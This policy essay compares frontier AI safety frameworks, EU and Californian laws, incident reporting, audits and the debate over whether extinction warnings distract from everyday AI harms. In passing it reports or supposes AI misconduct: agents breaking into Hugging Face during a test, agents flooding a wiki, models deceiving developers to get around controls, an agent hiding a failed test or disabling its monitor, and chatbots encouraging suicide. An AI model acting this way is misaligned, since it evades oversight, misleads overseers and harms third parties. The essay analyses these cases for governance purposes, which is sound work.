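Developers set out their policies on catastrophic risk in frontier safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and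 nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks on a similar scale. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and must show that it complies in some other way.

The companies' own frameworks only partly overlap with this list. The table compares the list with the categories in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

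| Risk in the EU Code | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Tracked | No threshold |
| Chemical to nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | All four tracked | Chemical and biological only |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement tracked; autonomy and undermining safeguards under research | Automated AI research and the ability to evade oversight | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
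| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked | Tracked, but "exploratory" | No threshold |

Anthropic's first framework has no cyber threshold, but in December 2025 the company published a second one to comply with Californian law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the second framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear risks too. OpenAI also has two frameworks, one for the dangers it considers most serious and one for its legal obligations.

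None of the three frameworks in the table has a threshold for biased decisions, lost privacy, sexual deepfakes or unemployment. Anthropic says it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and it addresses them through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google also has separate policies for other risks.

Whether a harm is on the list can make a large practical difference. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the highest of its cyber thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. After this discovery and the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also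 paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. If Astra had instead been extraordinarily good at manipulating people, it would have crossed no threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI has since promised to revise the framework.

### The dispute over manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking and weapons until April 2025, when it removed the category. Its new criteria require a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly, because it usually takes time and people can change their minds back. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave and its investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying.

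Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company as saying it had developed new tests for this ability. The following March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study in which researchers randomly assigned people to an explicitly steered model, a model without explicit steering, or no AI, then measured changes in their attitudes and behaviour.

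Google kept the threshold in its April 2026 framework but warned that it might change substantially. It also recommended weaker protection for the weights of a highly manipulative model than for those of a model that can automate AI research. Google reasoned that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

The following month, manipulation returned to OpenAI's policies too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it because the document has to meet the EU Code, but OpenAI defines capability levels only for the other three risks in the document. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better answer to influence operations than testing a model beforehand. The older framework still leaves out persuasion, and OpenAI (2026) says it remains the basis for how the company handles the most serious risks.

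Each company's argument is partly right. A test before release can measure how far a model shifts opinions in conversation, as the experiments described earlier did, but it can't measure how many people someone will later reach with the model. Monitoring after release can reveal a campaign that is reaching millions, but it starts too late if a system persuades its own overseers during development. OpenAI could still catch some manipulation of overseers, because its document mentions deception under loss of control.

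GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. In this case the influence ran the other way, when a European list led an American company to restore a category to its policy, though it did not make the company set a threshold.

### Two Californian laws

California has separate laws for the two kinds of harm, both of which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers catastrophic risks. It applies to companies that train models with at least 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter rules apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Kodama and Chen's list of the risks that these large developers must assess and manage covers AI systems that evade control, AI systems that commit crimes such as murder or extortion on their own, autonomous cyberattacks,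 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it does not include manipulation.

OpenAI's legal framework, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" than most of the research described so far. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic's own policy, by contrast, reserves the word for harms such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

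The words "single incident" also exclude most of the accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh worries about. If criminals used a model for 500,000 separate frauds that cost victims $4,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the stricter rules. Developers also decide much of what they promise, so the fine does little if their promises are weak. Competition gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic used to commit to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but dropped that commitment in February 2026,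 arguing that the most careless companies would otherwise set the pace.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for preventing its chatbot from encouraging suicide and for referring users in danger to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. The law sets no minimum amount of computing power, so it can apply to a small company that SB 53 doesn't cover. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

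The two laws could still concern the same fault in a model. A chatbot may agree with a suicidal teenager because its training rewarded agreement, and a similar fault might lead an agent to hide a failed test from its overseers. But SB 243 requires operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services, not how they trained the model. Those reports may help officials prevent suicides, though officials would learn little from them about whether the same training had caused other problems.

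### Where the UK and Congress draw the line

The UK divided the harms differently, according to whether they involved crime or security. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which ran the hacking tests described earlier, the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would study serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But it also gave the institute a new team, run jointly with the interior ministry, to study everyday harms that are crimes, such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

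This fits the evidence on causal pathways fairly well, since fraud has some links to catastrophic misuse, while biased hiring software has no established link. A security institute may therefore be the wrong place for work on bias, though this doesn't mean that bias needs less attention from the government as a whole.

In the United States, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main proposals that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

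- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. They are mainly about dangerous models, so people with everyday complaints about AI would still depend largely on state laws, such as SB 243, and on older laws against fraud and discrimination.

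### Incident reports that include near misses

Incident reporting could cover both kinds of harm, because one report can record the harm that happened and the harm that nearly did. But definitions of an incident vary greatly. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the public AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm. They also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely.

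The EU's rules cover a wide range of harms, but most of them only after they happen. Signatories to the Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. "Fundamental rights" could include discrimination, so reportable incidents may include everyday harms that the Code's four specified risks leave out.

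California's rules cover far fewer harms but include one important kind of near miss. Developers must report deaths or injuries from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and stolen model weights that lead to death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is harmed. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk, and deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a usual deadline of 72 hours.

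Many precursors would fall outside SB 53's reporting requirements, including the theft of a control-room password in the earlier example. Nobody died, no model weights went missing and no model deceived its developer, so the developer would not have to report the theft.

A gap in Europe's coverage became clear when OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts to a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode did not fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories, and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks without making it public. On 16 September 2026 the company took a useful but voluntary step by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

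Ortega (2025) makes a stronger proposal in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help people without security training find and exploit flaws in realistic systems. If a biology student used the model to break into her own website, nobody would be harmed, but the developer would have to report it because the claim now looked doubtful. Ortega models the proposal on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and high-risk biology, which already cover near misses. The government could also investigate the cause of an incident and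 require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

The proposal deliberately leaves out everyday harms. It also depends on developers making specific claims, since a developer that promised only "reasonable protection" would rarely have to admit that anything had weakened its case.

To cover both kinds of harm, officials would need to sort reports twice, by the number of victims and by how close each incident came to something worse. If an agency received 10,000 reports a year and investigated only the 100 with the most victims, it would find the largest frauds but probably miss a stolen password that nearly led to something worse. Reports from the public would also be important. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

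### What outside auditors can see

Under the EU Code, a developer should have independent outsiders evaluate each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. Kodama and Chen explain that these evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends at least twenty business days for the work.

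Auditors' access largely determines which harms they can find. With only the public chatbot, they can count biased answers and bad medical advice. They need a version without safeguards to learn what a thief could do with the weights. They need internal records to learn whether agents get around their restrictions inside the company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

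American companies have agreed to audits as well. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If those standards concern only procedure, an auditor might confirm that the right manager approved every release without finding out whether the models were dangerous.

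### Which warnings does the law protect?

SB 53 gives special protection to Californian employees who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, for example to the attorney general or federal authorities. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but the company need not have broken any law.

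Another Californian law protects employees more generally if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. An engineer could rely on it if she reported that her company's hiring software illegally rejected older applicants. She might not be protected if she reported that a companion chatbot was making its users lonelier, because that may be legal. Protection for reporting everyday harms therefore depends mostly on whether the conduct is illegal, while protection for reporting catastrophic risks can also depend on the danger itself.

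This makes the companies' frameworks more valuable than they would seem from the fines alone. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so any Californian employee can report a broken promise as a violation, even those not involved in risk assessment. In Europe, signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, employees with contracts under EU law have also had enforceable protection.

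### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, works best when the harm is large enough to justify a lawsuit and small enough for the company to afford. Suppose a company worth $200 billion can earn $5 billion from releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $2 billion, and the release still looks profitable. A catastrophe might also leave no working courts to hear a lawsuit.

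A lawsuit over a precursor avoids this problem, because the company still exists and can pay. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not ruled on that claim yet.

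The break-in would fit SB 53's reporting rules poorly. It killed nobody and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests might not apply, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The EU's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the break-in much better.

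If a court bases the penalty only on what the break-in cost its victims, a large developer could treat the next one as an ordinary business expense. A penalty that also reflected how far the agents got, and how little prevented something worse, would give developers a much stronger reason to prevent precursors. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face well. A developer would owe nothing under that rule if its agent disabled its monitor and did nothing else, because no third party would be involved.

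## Does attention to one kind of harm take resources from the other?

Every law, audit and investigation takes money and staff time that could have gone to another problem. Many critics say warnings about extinction take these resources away from the harms AI already causes. Others worry that dealing with everyday harms leaves nobody time to prepare for a catastrophe. Either could happen even if the two kinds of harm share no causes, because the same officials, donors and researchers often deal with both.

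### The case against talking about doom

*AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), an Axios interview, gives the view of the business professor Ethan Mollick. Mollick accepts that people should worry about an apocalypse, but says there are "1,000 other things" to worry about that are already going to happen. One is the effect on jobs, and he wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. Similar complaints are common, including *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026).

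Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of warnings of catastrophe has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each warning with billions more dollars. On this view, the people who fear a catastrophe, and who have raised perhaps a billion dollars to prevent it, have made AI more dangerous.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the most careful version of the claim that attention to extinction risk takes resources from other AI harms, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose, so making extinction a global priority leaves less time and money for protecting workers and privacy and for addressing biased decisions. They also describe cases where measures against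 one kind of harm could worsen another, which would be a problem even for a government with unlimited time. Limits on publishing AI models, for example, might keep a dangerous system out of circulation but could also make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI or compete with the largest companies. Richards and colleagues don't want research on existential risk to stop, and they expect some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation, to be useful now.

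AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, accepts in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory help each other. But it thinks this no longer holds when funders set priorities, as some do, by multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live.

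Suppose a grant could either save 1,000 lives or lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If the funder counts only the 8 billion people alive today, the second option saves eight lives on average. If it also counts 10 million billion people who might live in the future, the second option saves 10 million, which hardly any everyday programme could match.

Loi and colleagues add that such calculations favour dangers with short causal chains, which are easier to model. They propose a longer chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats. This would make everyday violations a risk factor in Ord's sense. They consider this chain about as plausible as misalignment but give no numerical estimate for either.

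### When everyday matters crowd out catastrophe

Public interest in extinction from AI had faded by early 2026. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that people moved on once they were using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. Six months later the subject was back. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Marcus reproduces a post with 37.2 million views in which an Anthropic researcher agreed with Coxon. Because public attention can change this much in six months, it is a poor guide to how much lasting work either kind of harm receives.

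BP's Texas City refinery, which focused on slips and falls, is the clearest example of attention to everyday harms crowding out preparation for a disaster. Something similar could happen at an AI company that judged its safety team by the number of user complaints. The team would have little reason to spend three months testing for a failure that no user had ever seen.

### Testing the claim step by step

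Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote the distraction claim out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future.
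- It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times as much as the year before. The success of ChatGPT explains this growth more simply than warnings about extinction do, and it probably caused many of the warnings too. Investment and warnings could therefore have risen together without either causing the other, which is also a problem for Marcus's argument.

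Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing down dangers, as tobacco companies did. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would also take a big risk by telling the public that its product might kill them. As for politicians, in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias may focus on cleaning up training data, which may do nothing about existential risk. Their examples show that politicians and companies still attend to present harms, but not how much more they would have done without warnings about existential risk. One coauthor works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, just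 as AlgorithmWatch campaigns on present ones.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to critics of the focus on existential risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. People can easily care about both, but it may be harder to find the resources to address both. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on everyday harms. Warnings about extinction persuade it to spend 30 days, 18 of them on catastrophe. Everyday harms now get 12 days instead of ten, although their share has fallen from 100% to 40%. If the committee can't find any extra days and divides its ten in the same proportions, everyday harms get only four. A falling share is therefore not enough to show that catastrophic risk has taken resources from everyday harms, because we also need to know whether the total could grow.

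### What headlines about extinction do to readers

The best experimental evidence concerns ordinary people's opinions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the UK. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style wouldn't affect the results.

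Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter. Headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently lower any rating of present harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this increase was weaker in the third experiment. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

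One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, headlines about extinction lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the fall narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the large number of hypotheses. When Hoes and Gilardi tried again with more people, the rating rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Given those data, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

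Participants giving these ratings didn't have to choose between harms, because they could call every harm on the list serious. A minister with £10 million to spend can't give all of it to each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against a simple kind of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also don't measure competition for newspaper space. An editor who puts Coxon's warning on the front page has to move another story, even if readers stay just as worried about biased hiring software.

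Reading five headlines once is also very different from being exposed to years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Where the money comes from

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown quickly. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to AI safety. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 total, and Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million to AI in 2025, or 86% of its total, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

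These figures don't add up to a reliable total, because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish some of its AI safety grants and some sums overlap with those that recipients announce. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes money that a research organisation received partly from these same funders.

Work on everyday harms has large donors too. In November 2023, at the height of an earlier wave of warnings about extinction, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025, foundations including Ford and MacArthur launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on subjects such as jobs, education and democracy. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding in 2023 and that public interest in the subject held steady or grew.

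AI safety has taken money from work on everyday AI harms only if its donors would otherwise have funded that work. This seems doubtful for the largest of them. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). Manifund, a website that connects donors with projects, describes an arrangement in which Coefficient donates some of its investments to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its AI policy funding doesn't depend on companies the policy would affect. If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety, much of the money might therefore go to global health rather than to work on everyday AI harms.

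The gift to GiveWell is also evidence against the strictest form of AlgorithmWatch's objection. A funder that based every decision on the calculation about future generations would not give $1 billion to protect people from diseases such as malaria. But Coefficient may still reason that way within its AI budget, where work on present harms and work on preventing extinction would compete for the same money.

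Work on both kinds of harm receives little money compared with the AI industry. In 2023 alone, investors put 75 times as much into generative AI as the $336 million that Loi and colleagues criticise. A modest levy on AI companies could fund more work on both.

The trade-off is harder to see inside those companies because they rarely publish how much they spend on each kind of harm. Some efforts clearly take a lot of computing power, such as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, but only OpenAI knows whether that power would otherwise have gone to reducing flattery or to training the next model.

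### Officials and experts have limited time

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 489 full-time staff at 45 organisations that work on AI safety without doing technical research, for example on policy. If one of these staff members spends the spring drafting rules for reporting stolen model weights, she can't spend those months on rules for hiring software. A donor can create more such jobs within weeks, but training someone to do them well takes years.

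The UK explicitly chose between kinds of harm when it turned its AI Security Institute towards security and crime and away from bias, though work on everyday crimes such as fraud also benefited.

Legislatures seem to have handled both kinds of harm. In autumn 2025, California enacted SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, within weeks of each other. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes. We can't tell how many more laws on everyday harms would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it is hard to argue that talk of extinction has blocked such laws entirely.

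Influence over the agenda may matter more than the number of laws. Loi and colleagues note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that a funder gained access, but not that everyday harms got less attention as a result. The forums the senators organised also covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

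Some work addresses both kinds of harm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK's House of Lords warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears for human existence distract them from more immediate issues. The Lords' list of near-term security risks included cyberattacks, so an official who gets power companies to install updates faster is working on both a near-term risk and one of the threat models for catastrophe. Some technical safeguards also help with both, though less reliably than one might hope. Investigating biased hiring software addresses only the near-term harm, so it does compete for officials' time with work on catastrophic risk.

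### Two research fields that rarely meet

Academics also divide their time, mostly between AI safety, which includes work on catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 relevant papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. Neither field dominates these conferences, although many safety papers deal with ordinary reliability rather than catastrophe.

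Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields and found that the best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of them, which they take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure was still 86.4% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" to authors at random, so it seems to reflect mainly a general pattern in academia, where a few people write papers with a great many others.

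Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had an AI model score 3,555 papers for how seriously each one engaged with the other field's arguments and how far it combined the two sets of concerns. They checked 272 of the scores themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately often, so the exact counts are uncertain.

| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
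|---|---|
| Doesn't engage with it in any depth | 95.4% of the total |
| Places its concerns alongside its own | 72 |
| Connects the problems of both fields | 59 |
| Rejects or attacks it | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be in the last group. Some of them make the distraction claim, that fear of future threats obscures present harms.

The 95.4% is weaker evidence of a divide than it looks, because some papers, such as one on making an image classifier ignore visual noise, have no particular reason to discuss discrimination. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found many problems that both fields study separately. Both try to explain why a model gave a certain answer, criticize misleading benchmarks and undisclosed training data, and study malicious use and weak governance. Both also try to get models to follow human values, the topic on which papers most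 often connect the two fields. Papers rarely connect them on technical robustness. None of the 59 connecting papers dealt with resistance to attacks, a subject of about a fifth of the papers that don't engage with the other field.

Neither study measured budgets or working hours, so they can't show that one field takes resources from the other. They do suggest that the two fields waste resources by solving the same problems separately. If an ethics group and a safety group each spend a year building a tool to explain a model's decisions, a joint project might free several months for problems that only one of them cares about. How often this would work is unknown, because a tool that explains why a loan was refused may not help with an agent that hides its plans.

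### Can everyday harms win support for preventing catastrophe?

Some campaigners want to use the public's greater interest in everyday harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, covering six themes, would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Unlike the ratings in the headline experiments, this method forces people to choose between messages.

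Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about existential risk did worst overall. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider present harms more likely. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They also note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news of suicides linked to chatbots spread.

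But choosing a message in a survey is much easier than calling a politician. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for organisations that try to influence policy or public opinion, so they have a practical interest in finding a message that works.

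They argue that worry about everyday harms would create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI's risks, but the test had no question about which measures people wanted. A parent alarmed by a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide might support a law like SB 243, which does not address engineered viruses. A worker who fears losing her job might ask for retraining or income support, which could reduce unrest but wouldn't make a misaligned system safer. Independent audits, reports of near misses and a regulator with the power to inspect models could help with both kinds of harm, but few voters are likely to ask for them unprompted.

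Suppose a campaign about extinction would win 10 days of a legislature's time, all for measures against catastrophe, while a campaign about jobs and children would win 50. The second campaign would do more to prevent catastrophe only if more than 10 of its days went to measures that work against both kinds of harm. Campaigners could make that more likely by asking for a specific measure, such as an audit that tests how a chatbot treats lonely teenagers and whether it deceives its overseers. They would have to be open about the second purpose, because parents who joined to protect their children might leave if they later learned that the organisers were mainly worried about catastrophe.
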